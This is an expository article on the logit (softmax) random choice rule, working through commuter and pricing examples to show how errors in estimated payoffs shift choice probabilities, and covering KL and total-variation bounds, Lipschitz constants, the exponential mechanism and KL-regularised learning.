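# How errors in estimated payoffs change the predictions of random choice rules

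## Choosing at random in proportion to exponentiated utility

A random choice rule converts the payoffs of a set of options into a probability of choosing each one. An option's payoff, or utility, is a number for how good it is for the chooser. The most widely used rule is the logit rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its payoff. Machine-learning researchers call it softmax, and physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution. Economists use it to estimate consumer demand, and game theorists use it to define the logit equilibrium, in which every player follows the rule given the other players' actual choice probabilities.

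Most of these uses require estimating the payoffs, and estimates are rarely exact. Suppose a commuter values the train at 2 and the bus at 1, but an analyst predicting her choice estimates the bus's value at 1.2. How far off is the prediction?

For any number of options, the logit rule is

p_i = exp(λu_i) / Σ_j exp(λu_j)

where p_i is the probability of option i, u_i is its payoff and the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number λ is the precision: it sets how sharply choice responds to payoff differences, and its inverse goes by the name of temperature or noise level. At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1 and all options are equally likely. As λ grows without limit, the probability of the best option tends to 1, a limit that the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from Lausanne, derives by dividing the formula through by one option's own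 term, so that only payoff differences remain. The logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities, the log-odds, is simply λ(u_i − u_j).

With λ = 1, the predicted probability of taking the train is 73.1% using the true payoffs and 69.0% using the analyst's numbers, so an error of 0.2 in one payoff changes the prediction by about four percentage points. With λ = 10, the two probabilities are 99.995% and 99.97%. The error barely changes the predicted probability of taking the train, but it raises the probability of taking the bus more than sevenfold.

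### Three derivations

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the rule in 1959 from an axiom about choice frequencies alone. The axiom is that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. For example, a commuter who takes the train three times as often as the bus when those are her only options will keep to that ratio after a cycle path opens. If every option also has some chance of being chosen, we can pick any option as a benchmark and give each option a weight equal to its odds against the benchmark. The probability of choosing an option from any set is then its weight divided by the sum of the weights in that set. Writing each weight as exp(v), where v is its logarithm, gives the logit formula with v in place of λu. Luce's result requires choices from every possible set of options, which real datasets seldom contain. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024),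 in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, give the condition for whatever sets a dataset has. The axiom is least plausible when two options are nearly identical, as Gérard Debreu objected in 1960.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the rule in a different way in 1974. His chooser always takes the option with the highest total, which is the payoff u_i plus a random shock that varies from one occasion to the next and is independent across options. Louis Thurstone had set up such a model in 1927 with normal shocks, which lead to the probit formula. The logit rule needs shocks from the Gumbel distribution, which stay below x with probability exp(−exp(−λx)). If option i's total is t, a rival j falls below t with probability exp(−exp(λu_j)·exp(−λt)). The probability that all rivals do so is the product of these terms, so their exponents add, and averaging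 over t gives exp(λu_i) divided by the sum of the same expression over all options. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) reports that no other distribution of independent, identical shocks yields Luce's form, though he calls the distribution Weibull. Precision λ measures how small the shocks are. Their variance is π²/(6λ²) (TFResource, *The Multinomial Logit Model*), so at λ = 1 their standard deviation is about 1.28, more than the gap between train and bus.

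A third derivation has the chooser pick an entire probability distribution p and pay for moving it away from a starting point. The starting point is a reference distribution q, the probabilities with which she would choose before looking at the payoffs. She maximises the regularised payoff,

Σ_i p_i u_i − (1/λ) Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

which is the expected payoff minus 1/λ times the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of p from q: the average log-ratio of p to q, taken under p, and zero only when the two agree. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, read the second term as the cost of thinking. They require that a decision reached in two steps cost the sum of its steps. Probabilities of successive steps multiply, and only a logarithm turns products into sums, hence the logarithm in the cost. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*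 (2026) works out the maximum by setting the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. This makes log(p_i / q_i) equal to λu_i plus a constant, or

p_i = q_i exp(λu_i) / Σ_j q_j exp(λu_j).

When q is uniform, the reference terms cancel and the plain logit rule remains. *GIST* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, contains a shorter proof that the p just given maximises the regularised payoff. The regularised payoff of any distribution equals a constant minus 1/λ times its KL divergence from p, so every other distribution falls short of the maximum by 1/λ times its divergence.

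The reference distribution can matter as much as the payoffs. If the commuter's habit, before she compares the options, is to take the bus four days in five, the formula with λ = 1 gives the train a probability of 40% instead of 73%. At λ = 0 she now follows her habit instead of choosing each option with equal probability, but as λ goes to infinity she still chooses the best option. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay derive a formula of the same form for a chooser who does not know the payoffs and for whom learning about them takes effort. Her prior beliefs take the place of q. In their model, a mistaken belief therefore changes her choices through the reference distribution, while the true payoffs stay in the exponent.

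How much do these derivations really establish about the exponential? Less than their number suggests, according to Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*. Luce's weights are positive numbers, and one can write a positive number as a square just as well as an exponential. McFadden's 1974 argument contains an axiom equivalent to assuming that choice between two options is already logit. The entropy cost of Matějka and McKay is one member of a large family of possible costs. Breitmoser's own route adds to Luce's axiom the requirement that choice stay the same when every payoff rises by the same amount. The log-odds of two options can then depend only on their payoff difference. They also add up along a chain, since the log-odds of train against bus plus those of bus against bicycle equal those of train against bicycle, and a well-behaved function of differences that adds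 up in this way has to be proportional to the difference. (Two further axioms rule out effects of labels and of the payoffs of third options.)

In Luce's construction, v is just the logarithm of a choice frequency, so we can get v wrong only by misjudging that frequency. When payoffs are measured on their own scale, such as money or minutes, an estimate of them can be wrong independently of any choice. The exponential is then a substantive assumption about how that error affects behaviour.

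### Shifting and scaling the payoffs

Adding a constant c to every payoff does not change the choice probabilities, because exp(λ(u_i + c)) = exp(λc)·exp(λu_i) and the factor exp(λc) cancels from the numerator and every term of the denominator. The commuter with payoffs of 2 and 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with payoffs of 102 and 101. For the same reason, the positive mean of the Gumbel shocks does not affect the probabilities, because it is the same for every option.

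Multiplying every payoff by a positive c has the same effect as multiplying λ by c, since only the product λu_i enters the formula. If λ is 6 when payoffs are in hours, it is 0.1 when the same payoffs are in minutes. The size of a payoff error therefore has no meaning apart from λ, and its effect on the predictions depends on λ times the error. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that when payoffs are weighted sums of observed attributes, choice data reveal only λ times each weight, and researchers customarily set λ to 1 and treat these products as the weights. He adds that a parameter the data cannot identify still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the fitted model to a specific case.

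Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2023), in *Decomposable Stochastic Choice*, argue that one person should have one λ. Suppose she chooses a shirt and an unrelated breakfast cereal. If the two choices are treated as one decision, their payoffs add, and if they are treated separately, their probabilities multiply. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz prove that, under mild further conditions, only the logit rule with the same precision in every decision gives the same answer both ways. It does so because the exponential function turns sums into products. In the experiments that Breitmoser reviews, however, people choose consistently across tasks when the range of possible outcomes is the same, and much less so when it differs, as would happen if precision changed with the range. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz accept that real behaviour fits their condition only approximately, and they prove that approximate fit still implies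 a rule close to logit. But a λ fitted to small stakes is at best a guess about large ones, and that guess matters as much as the payoff error, because the rule multiplies the error by λ.

### Acting on estimates and predicting from them

An agent may put estimated payoffs into the formula to choose its own actions, or an analyst may do so to predict someone else's choices. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) models an AI system as an agent of the first kind. The reference distribution is the vendor's aligned baseline for the system's outputs, and the payoff is how well an output performs the task. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* takes the analyst's approach, using the same formula to model how a person responds to an assistant.

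The effect of a payoff error depends on who makes it. If the commuter herself overrates the bus by 0.2, she takes it on 31% of days and is a little worse off. If only the analyst overrates it, she still takes it on 27% of days, and his forecast is four percentage points too high. An analyst who knows the bus's correct value will also predict her choices badly if she is mistaken about it, because she acts on her own estimate.

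The two users also attribute the randomness to different sources. EPFL's lecture slides *Choice theory* contrast a decision-maker who uses stochastic decision rules with an analyst who lacks information, including about unobserved attributes, unobserved differences in taste and measurement error. In the second case the commuter's choice may be fully deterministic, and the shocks represent what the analyst cannot observe. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz point to a substantial body of research on the possibility that some randomness would remain even if the analyst knew everything about the person and her circumstances. A single choice from each of many people cannot distinguish the two cases because, as McFadden notes, one person who redraws her utilities on every occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing utilities, from which the experimenter draws at random.

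### Kinds of payoff error

The payoff error e_i of an option is its estimated payoff minus its true payoff. A common error is the same for every option, so by the shift property it does not change the logit probabilities. A differential error varies between options, and its size is the error spread Δ, the largest payoff error minus the smallest. For example, Δ is 0.2 if the analyst overrates the bus by 0.2 and estimates the train correctly, or if the analyst overrates the bus by 0.1 and underrates the train by 0.1.

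A random error with mean zero comes from noise, such as a small sample of journeys, and averages out over repeated estimates of the same payoff. A systematic error has the same direction every time. For example, estimates from a survey that leaves out crowding will be too high for the bus, however many people answer it. Rare large errors need separate treatment because an average doesn't reveal them. An average error of 0.02 over a thousand options may mean 0.02 on each, which is harmless, or 20 on a single option and none on the rest. With λ = 1, that option's weight is about 485 million times what it should be.

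### Measuring how far the prediction moves

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each option. For the commuter, whose choice probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9% but were forecast as 69.0% and 31.0%, the distance is 0.041.

The KL divergence of the true distribution from the forecast is 0.731·log(0.731/0.690) + 0.269·log(0.269/0.310), or about 0.0041 with natural logarithms. Unlike total variation distance, it depends on which distribution comes first, and it responds strongly to options that the second distribution makes too unlikely. If a traveller uses the bus on one day in a hundred and the forecast is one day in ten thousand, the total variation distance is only 0.0099, a quarter of the commuter's, but the KL divergence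 is 0.036, about nine times the commuter's. Putting the forecast first lowers the divergence to 0.0095. Total variation distance is adequate for predicting how many commuters will be on the train tomorrow, but it stays small even when a forecast nearly rules out something that happens every few months.

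## How a payoff error changes the choice probabilities

Suppose option i has probability p_i under the true payoffs, and someone puts the estimates u_i + e_i into the logit rule instead. The weight of option i becomes exp(λu_i + λe_i), which equals exp(λu_i)·exp(λe_i). Dividing the numerator and denominator of the rule by the old total weight, Σ_j exp(λu_j), replaces each exp(λu_i) with p_i, so the new probability is

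p′_i = p_i exp(λe_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(λe_j).

The denominator, written E_p[exp(λe)], is the average of exp(λe) over the options, weighted by their true probabilities. The identity holds for errors of any size and depends on the true payoffs only through these probabilities.

Suppose the commuter also has a bicycle, which she values at 1, the same as the bus. With λ = 1 she takes the train with probability 57.6%, and the bus and the bicycle with probability 21.2% each. If an analyst overestimates the value of the bus by 0.2, his error multiplies its probability by exp(0.2), or 1.221, and all three probabilities are then divided by 1.047 so that they sum to 1. His forecast is 55.0% for the train, 24.7% for the bus and 20.2% for the bicycle. The train and the bicycle each lose 4.5% of their former probability, although he values both correctly.

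Dividing p′_i by p′_j removes the common denominator, and taking logarithms gives

log(p′_i / p′_j) = log(p_i / p_j) + λ(e_i − e_j).

Payoff errors shift the log-odds of choosing one option over another by λ times the difference between the two options' errors, regardless of what other options are available. An error common to all options cancels out. The estimates reverse the order of two options only if the error in their payoff difference is larger than the true gap between their payoffs. This cannot happen when that gap exceeds the error spread Δ.

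The same identity holds when the rule has a reference distribution, because p_i already includes q_i. It also covers mistakes about q and λ. Overstating an option's reference weight by a factor c has the same effect as overrating its payoff by log(c)/λ, so a given mistake about someone's habits is equivalent to a smaller payoff error when her precision λ is higher. Overstating λ by 10% has the same effect as multiplying every payoff by 1.1. The error in each payoff is then a tenth of that payoff, so Δ is a tenth of the range of payoffs.

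The denominator is an average, so it lies between the smallest and the largest value of exp(λe_i). The ratio p′_i / p_i therefore lies between exp(−λΔ) and exp(λΔ). Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove this bound for language models, which apply softmax to a list of scores to get a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have a version that uses the largest absolute error. With λ = 1, no log-probability changes by more than twice that error, because the option's own payoff and the logarithm of the total weight can each change by at most the largest error. They use the result to convert errors in an agent's estimates of how good its actions are into errors in its behaviour. The bound in terms of Δ is never weaker, since Δ is at most twice the largest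 absolute error, and it is much stronger when the errors are nearly the same for every option.

### Small errors

Differentiating the logit rule shows how each probability responds to a slight change in one payoff. Raising option i's own payoff increases p_i at the rate λp_i(1 − p_i), and raising the payoff of another option j lowers p_i at the rate λp_i p_j. In matrix notation the derivative is λ(diag(p) − pp^T), where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp^T has p_i p_j in row i and column j. Multiplying this matrix by the errors gives the change to first order:

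p′_i − p_i ≈ λp_i(e_i − ē), where ē = Σ_j p_j e_j.

Here ē is the average error, weighted by the choice probabilities. When the analyst overrates the bus by 0.2, ē is about 0.042, and the formula gives a rise in the bus's probability of 0.212 × 0.158, or 3.3 percentage points. The exact rise is 3.5 points.

Because only e_i − ē matters, an analyst can overestimate an option's payoff and still underestimate how often it is chosen. If he overestimates the train's payoff by 0.5 and the bus's by 0.2, ē is about 0.33, and his forecast for the bus drops from 21.2% to 18.2%.

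When only one payoff is wrong, that option's probability changes by about λp_i(1 − p_i)e_i. The product p_i(1 − p_i) is largest at p_i = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and shrinks to 0 as p_i approaches 0 or 1. With λ = 1, an error of 0.2 changes a probability of 50% by about 5 percentage points and a probability of 1% by about 0.2 percentage points.

Dong (2026) points out in *Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity* that multiplying the same matrix, diag(p) − pp^T, by a vector on both sides gives the variance of the vector's entries when they are drawn with probabilities p. For the payoff errors, this is Σ_i p_i e_i² − ē², the variance of the error across options weighted by their choice probabilities.

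### KL divergence

That variance determines the KL divergence when errors are small. By the reweighting identity, log(p_i / p′_i) equals log E_p[exp(λe)] − λe_i. Averaging under p gives

KL(p‖p′) = log E_p[exp(λe)] − λE_p[e].

For small errors, the logarithm is approximately λE_p[e] plus λ²/2 times the variance of e under p. The terms in E_p[e] cancel, so the divergence is about (λ²/2)Var_p(e). Halving every error cuts the divergence to about a quarter. For the commuter who chooses between a train and a bus, the variance is 0.2² × 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.0079. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.0039, and the exact value is 0.0041. An error on an option that people seldom choose adds little to the variance, but the approximation can be far off if that error is very large.

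*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) derives these formulas for a method that predicts how a language model would behave after training on a new reward, without doing the training. The method approximates the new reward with a combination of rewards implicit in already trained models, and the difference between the new reward and this approximation is a payoff error. The paper uses β for 1/λ and moves from the distribution based on the approximate reward to the one based on the true reward. The identity also holds in that direction, with the signs of the errors reversed and the averages taken under the distribution based on the approximate reward.

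They also derive an upper limit from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random quantities:

KL(p‖p′) ≤ λ²Δ²/8.

We can derive this by introducing the errors gradually. Let t run from 0 to λ, and give option i a probability proportional to p_i exp(te_i), so that t = 0 gives p and t = λ gives p′. The slope of log E_p[exp(te)] at t is the average error under the distribution at t, and the slope's derivative is the variance of the error under that distribution. The KL divergence is the height of this curve at t = λ above its tangent at t = 0. If the variance never exceeds V, the KL divergence is at most Vλ²/2.

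The errors lie in an interval of length Δ, so their variance is at most Δ²/4. Dong gives a short proof. If Y lies between a and b, then (Y − a)(b − Y) is never negative. Its average is (m − a)(b − m) − Var(Y), where m is the mean of Y. The variance is therefore at most (m − a)(b − m), which is largest when m is halfway between a and b, where it equals (b − a)²/4. Putting V = Δ²/4 into Vλ²/2 gives λ²Δ²/8.

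Hamidieh and colleagues compare this with a simpler argument. If every error lies within ε of a common value, replacing the true payoffs with the estimates changes any distribution's regularised payoff by at most ε, after subtracting that value. The distribution that is best for the estimates is then at most 2ε worse than the true optimum, which limits the divergence to 2λε. Hoeffding's lemma gives a limit of λ²ε²/2, which is smaller when λε is below 4. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the simpler argument gives 0.2 and Hoeffding's lemma gives 0.005. For large errors the simpler argument gives the smaller limit, because no log-ratio of probabilities can exceed λΔ, so their average can't either.

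### Total variation distance in the worst case

By the identity, the error multiplies the odds of any set A of options by the average of exp(λe) over the options in A, divided by its average over the remaining options. Both averages lie between exp(λe_min) and exp(λe_max), where e_min and e_max are the smallest and largest errors. The log-odds of A therefore change by at most λΔ.

A given movement in log-odds changes the probability most when it is centred on even odds. The worst case is thus a set whose log-odds go from −λΔ/2 to λΔ/2. Its probability rises from 1/(1 + exp(λΔ/2)) to 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ/2)), and the difference between these is the hyperbolic tangent of λΔ/4:

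total variation distance ≤ tanh(λΔ/4).

The forecast probability of any event can be off by at most 5.0 percentage points when λΔ is 0.2, 24.5 points when it is 1, 46.2 points when it is 2, and 76.2 points when it is 4. Wu and Xu prove the same inequality differently, by introducing the errors gradually, as in the proof for the KL divergence, and they identify the two-option case in which it holds with equality. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove a sharp bound of this form for any two probability distributions. Their bound replaces λΔ with the Hilbert distance, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the odds between two events differ from one distribution to the other. For two logit distributions, this distance equals λΔ.

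These bounds do not depend on the number of options, and having many options does not protect a forecast from an error that many of them share. Suppose a chooser with λ = 10 is indifferent between 100 options, and an analyst overrates one of them by 0.2. The analyst's forecast for that option rises from 1% to 6.9%. If the analyst instead overrates 27 of the options by 0.2, the forecast for that group rises from 27% to 73%, which is close to the largest change possible for λΔ = 2.

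tanh(λΔ/4) is never more than λΔ/4, and the two are close when the error is small. The simpler bound λΔ/4 also follows from the limit of λ²Δ²/8 on the KL divergence, because by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence.

### The Lipschitz constant

Research on the stability of learning algorithms often requires a limit on how far the list of probabilities can move when the list of payoffs moves by a given amount. The Lipschitz constant of a rule is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of payoff lists, the change in the probabilities is at most L times the change in the payoffs. Its value depends on the norm used to measure the two changes. For any r ≥ 1, the r-norm of a list is the r-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power r. This is the sum of the absolute values for r = 1 and the Euclidean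 length for r = 2, and it approaches the largest absolute value as r goes to infinity.

In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) proves that the constant is λ/2 for all of these norms. Many earlier papers had assumed λ, and one had reported λ/4. In the proof, the absolute values in row i of the derivative matrix add up to 2λp_i(1 − p_i), which is at most λ/2. The largest such row total is the constant for r = ∞, and the largest column total is the constant for r = 1. The two are equal because the matrix is symmetric. An interpolation inequality then shows that no r in between can have a larger constant.

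For r = 1 and r = ∞, the sensitivity reaches λ/2 whenever one option has a probability of exactly one half. With λ = 1 and n options, this happens when one payoff is log(n − 1) and the others are 0. For r strictly between 1 and ∞ and more than two options, the sensitivity never reaches λ/2 but approaches it as two options come to share nearly all the probability equally. In Nair's example, two payoffs are 0 and eight are −20, and a tiny change in the most sensitive direction gives a ratio of 0.49999995 at λ = 1.

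Dong and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both give a shorter proof for Euclidean length, using the variance. In a list of errors with Euclidean length 1, no two entries differ by more than √2, so their variance is at most one half. Dong also shows that λ/4 is the right constant when there are two options, the payoff of one is fixed, and we track one probability as the other payoff changes.

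Nair's bound depends on the size of the errors, so it can be very loose when they have a large common part. If λ = 1 and an analyst overrates every option by 5, the bound allows a probability to change by 2.5, even though no probability can change by more than 1 and the true change is zero. Subtracting the midpoint of the errors from each error before applying the bound fixes this. The largest remaining error is Δ/2, where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest errors, so no option's probability can change by more than λΔ/4.

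Nair also measured the sensitivity in trained models. Attention layers in language and vision models weight pieces of the input against each other by applying softmax to lists of scores. Nair took these lists from three sizes of Vision Transformer and from the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, added small random vectors of a fixed length, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. On one set of 100 prompts, the maximum was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. For a simulated agent that balances a pole using two actions, with λ = 4, he found 1.9996, just below the limit of 2.

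The theorem rules out values above λ/2, so the interesting finding is that the maximum comes close to it. Trained language models evidently can produce near-even splits between two entries, where softmax is most sensitive. But each figure for the language models is a maximum over a vast number of lists, so it does not show that such splits are common. The changes were also artificial, small and random, whereas an estimation error can be large and can favour the same options each time.

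### Two options and four cases

Suppose there are two options, and an error reduces the estimated gap between them by 0.2. It does not matter how the error divides between the two payoffs. The outcome depends on the true gap and on λ:

| True gap | λ | Probability of the better option, true → predicted | Total variation distance | Largest possible distance | Worse option becomes likelier by a factor of | KL divergence |
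|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 → 0.690 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 1.15 | 0.0041 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99995 → 0.99966 | 0.0003 | 0.462 | 7.4 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.525 → 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1.11 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 2.7 | 0.462 |

If the true payoff gap is 0.1 and the estimated gap is −0.1, the estimated ranking is reversed. At λ = 1, the choice is nearly a coin toss under either gap, so the forecast is off by only five percentage points. At λ = 10, the error changes the prediction from 73% to 27%. In both cases, the total variation distance is the largest possible for an error of this size at that λ, because the error is twice the true gap and moves the log-odds to the same distance on the other side of zero.

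When the true gap is 1 and the estimated gap is a fifth too small, raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the forecast much better by total variation distance, although it multiplies λΔ by ten. At λ = 10, the better option is almost certain to be chosen under either gap. Between these values of λ, the distance peaks at about 0.05 near λ = 1.7 and then falls towards zero. If the error is larger than the true gap, the estimates rank the wrong option first, and the distance tends to 1 as λ grows. If the error exactly equals the gap, the estimates tie, so the forecast stays at 50% for every λ and the distance tends to one half as λ grows.

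A payoff error therefore has little effect on the forecast, measured by total variation distance, when λΔ is small, in which case the payoffs do not matter. The effect is also small when λ is high but the best option leads every rival by clearly more than the errors can erase. The effect is large when λ is high and the gaps between the leading options are smaller than the spread of the errors.

Wu and Xu tested their bounds on real errors, which arise when different software runs the same trained language model. Rounding and the order of additions differ, so the scores that enter softmax differ slightly too. They compared nine set-ups of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts and found no violation of their bounds in 7,000 comparisons. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the scores by up to 0.28 on the average prompt and changed the top-ranked next token on 1.0%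 of prompts. Switching between two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention, in a low-precision number format, changed the scores by up to 2.08 on the average prompt and changed the top token on 8.0% of prompts.

At temperature 1, score differences of up to 2.08 in either direction would permit a total variation distance of up to 0.78, so the top token could have changed far more often than it did. One likely reason it did not is that 2.08 is the largest difference over the whole vocabulary, and most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. The changes were concentrated on prompts where the model's two leading tokens were nearly tied. Wu and Xu conclude that average benchmark scores can look fine while behaviour differs on exactly these prompts.

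### Absolute and relative changes

At a gap of 1 and λ = 10, the total variation distance is tiny, but the forecast gives the worse option 7.4 times its true probability, which is almost the largest factor possible, exp(λΔ) = 7.39. At a gap of 0.1 with the same λ, the distance is 1,600 times as large, but the factor is only 2.7.

The absolute and proportional measures disagree because they scale differently with the option's probability. To first order, p_i changes by λp_i(e_i − ē), which is a proportional change of λ(e_i − ē). A moderate error therefore cannot move a rare option's probability far in absolute terms. But it changes that probability proportionally more than the same error would change a common option's, because a common option's own error makes up much of the average ē and partly cancels.

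If 100,000 commuters all value the train at 2 and the bus at 1, with λ = 10, about 99,995 should take the train and 5 the bus. A forecast based on slightly wrong payoffs might predict 99,966 and 34 instead. The difference hardly matters to the railway, but the bus company would expect 34 passengers rather than 5. The error in an average over outcomes is at most the total variation distance times the range of the outcomes, so a small distance guarantees a small error only if no outcome is extreme. Using the same forecast, an insurer who pays out 10,000 whenever someone picks the worse option would expect to pay 3.35 per choice, when the correct figure is 0.45.

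The KL divergence is also too small to reveal this kind of error. It is 0.0002 with the true probabilities first and 0.0004 with the forecast first. The forecast gives the worse option, the bus, about one choice in 3,000, when the truth is one in 22,000. Correcting the mistake from data would be slow, because an analyst would have to observe about 9,000 choices without a bus trip before the probability of such a run under his forecast fell below 5%.

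## The view that random choice limits the damage

A tiny error can completely change the behaviour of a chooser who always takes the option with the highest estimated payoff. Suppose the train is worth 0.01 more than the bus to each of 100,000 commuters, and all of them underrate the train by 0.02. If they pick the option that seems best, all 100,000 take the bus. If they follow the logit rule with λ = 1, the share taking the train falls from 50.25% to 49.75%, so the railway loses only 500 passengers.

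Picking the best option is discontinuous in the payoffs, because the probability of taking the train jumps from 0 to 1 as its payoff passes the bus's. The logit rule is continuous, and an error of spread Δ cannot change the probability of any event by more than λΔ/4. But under any continuous rule, the train's probability passes through every value in between as it rises from near 0 to near 1, so the rule must sometimes select the worse option when the payoffs are nearly tied. The argument for random choice is that this sacrifices little payoff, since the worse option is then almost as good as the better one.

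### The exponential mechanism

A rule whose choices respond only slightly to its inputs also reveals little about them. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, apply this idea to auctions of goods in unlimited supply, such as digital downloads. In these auctions, a single bidder can drastically change which price brings in the most revenue, and a price slightly too high can bring in nothing. They draw the price at random using a logit rule, in which the payoff of each price is the revenue it would bring in given the bids. Computer scientists call this rule the exponential mechanism.

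The rule has to be ε-differentially private, which means that changing one person's data never makes any set of outcomes more than exp(ε) times as likely. Avigad (2008) goes through the proof in lecture slides with the same title as the paper. Suppose one person's data can raise or lower each option's payoff by at most s. Changing that person's data then has the same effect as a payoff error with a spread of at most 2s, so no probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2λs). Setting λ to ε/(2s) makes the rule ε-differentially private. The proof also works with a reference distribution that does not depend on the data.

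Suppose a seller must price a song at either 1 or 0.5, and 101 people would pay up to 1 while another 100 would pay up to 0.5. The higher price brings in 101 and the lower one 100.5. If one of the 101 claims that he would pay only 0.5, revenue at the higher price drops to 100. A seller who picks the best price then switches to the lower one, and the liar saves 0.5. Under the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1, λ is 0.05, because one bid changes the revenue at any price by at most 1. The lie raises the probability of the lower price from 49.4% to 50.6%, so the liar gains only 0.006 on average.

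More generally, a participant who values every outcome between 0 and 1 can gain at most exp(ε) − 1 by lying, which is 0.105 here. The protection weakens if t people coordinate their lies, because the factor exp(ε) becomes exp(tε). Ten people could then make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely. The values of ε also add up when a seller runs several mechanisms on the same people's data.

### Smoothness against closeness to the maximum

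With two prices, the seller earns 100.75 on average instead of 101, a small loss. But if she also considers 1,000 prices above 1, at which nobody buys, each has a weight of exp(−0.05 × 101), or 0.0064, relative to the price of 1, and together they are more than six times as likely to be chosen as that price. To choose them less often, she needs a higher λ, which gives each bidder more influence.

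With n options and a uniform reference distribution, λ = log(n)/δ is enough to keep the logit rule's expected payoff less than δ below the maximum. Always taking the best option has a KL divergence of log(n), so its regularised payoff is the maximum payoff minus log(n)/λ. The logit rule's regularised payoff is at least that high, and its expected payoff is higher still. For the seller with 1,002 prices, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 10 this way requires λ = 0.69, at which one bidder could make a price four times as likely. For a shortfall of at most 1, the factor is about a million, which is effectively no privacy.

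In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) investigate whether another rule could offer a better trade-off between smoothness and expected payoff than the logit rule. They measure changes in the probabilities by Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence and, at its extreme, the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The logit rule with λ = log(n)/δ has a Lipschitz constant below 2log(n)/δ, while every rule whose expected payoff stays within δ of the maximum has a constant above (log(n) − 2)/(4δ). With 1,002 options, these bounds are 13.8/δ and 1.2/δ. Another rule might therefore be up to eleven times as smooth, but the constant of any rule that stays within δ of the maximum must still grow with log(n) and 1/δ.

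How the logit rule compares with other rules depends on how changes are measured. Epasto and colleagues also construct a piecewise linear rule that never picks an option whose payoff is more than δ below the best. No such rule can be smooth under Rényi divergence, because an option whose probability rises from zero becomes infinitely more likely. But if we add up the absolute changes in the payoffs and in the probabilities, the total change in probabilities under the piecewise linear rule is at most 4/δ times the total change in payoffs, for any number of options n. Under the logit rule, the largest possible ratio is at least log(n)/(2δ). These bounds prove that the piecewise linear rule is smoother only when there are more than about 3,000 options.

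Other rules' advantage over the logit rule disappears when error is measured by the largest error on any single option and the change in behaviour by total variation distance. Every rule that stays within δ of the maximum then has a Lipschitz constant at least proportional to log(n)/δ, and the logit rule is as smooth as any other up to a constant factor. This is the most relevant case for an analyst who knows only that no estimate is off by more than some amount.

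The discussion so far concerns errors of a given absolute size. If payoffs are positive and estimates are accurate to within a given percentage, Epasto and colleagues recommend applying the logit rule to the logarithms of the payoffs. The probability of option i is then proportional to u_i raised to the power λ. Such a rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best payoff, but they prove that no rule with that guarantee can limit how much the choice probabilities respond to absolute errors.

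### The loss in regularised payoff

An agent that puts estimates into the logit rule chooses with probabilities p′ instead of p. As we saw, its regularised payoff then falls short of the maximum by (1/λ)KL(p′‖p). Since the divergence is at most λ²Δ²/8,

loss in regularised payoff ≤ λΔ²/8.

A commuter with λ = 1 who overrates the bus by 0.2 loses 0.0042, just under the limit of 0.0050. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The loss is second-order because a smooth function is nearly flat around its maximum, so small departures from p lower its value very little. The loss also never exceeds Δ, which is the tighter limit when λΔ is above 8. Both limits are too loose to be useful if even one option is wildly overrated, because Δ is then huge.

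An agent needs less data when the loss is second-order. The average of n noisy observations typically misses the true payoff by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the loss were proportional to this error, cutting the loss to a tenth would take a hundred times as many observations. A loss proportional to λ times the squared error falls as λ/n, so ten times as many are enough.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turn this reasoning into a theorem about an agent that learns the payoffs by acting. In each round the agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a noisy reward. It starts with a class of possible reward functions, one of which is correct. To reduce the regularised loss to a small target τ, it needs on the order of λ/τ rounds, multiplied by the logarithm of the effective size of the class. Earlier analyses of the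 same problem gave 1/τ² in place of λ/τ. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some problems require at least the smaller of λ/τ and 1/τ², with the same logarithmic factor. The new bound is therefore an improvement only when τ is below 1/λ, a threshold that is lower for an agent with a higher λ.

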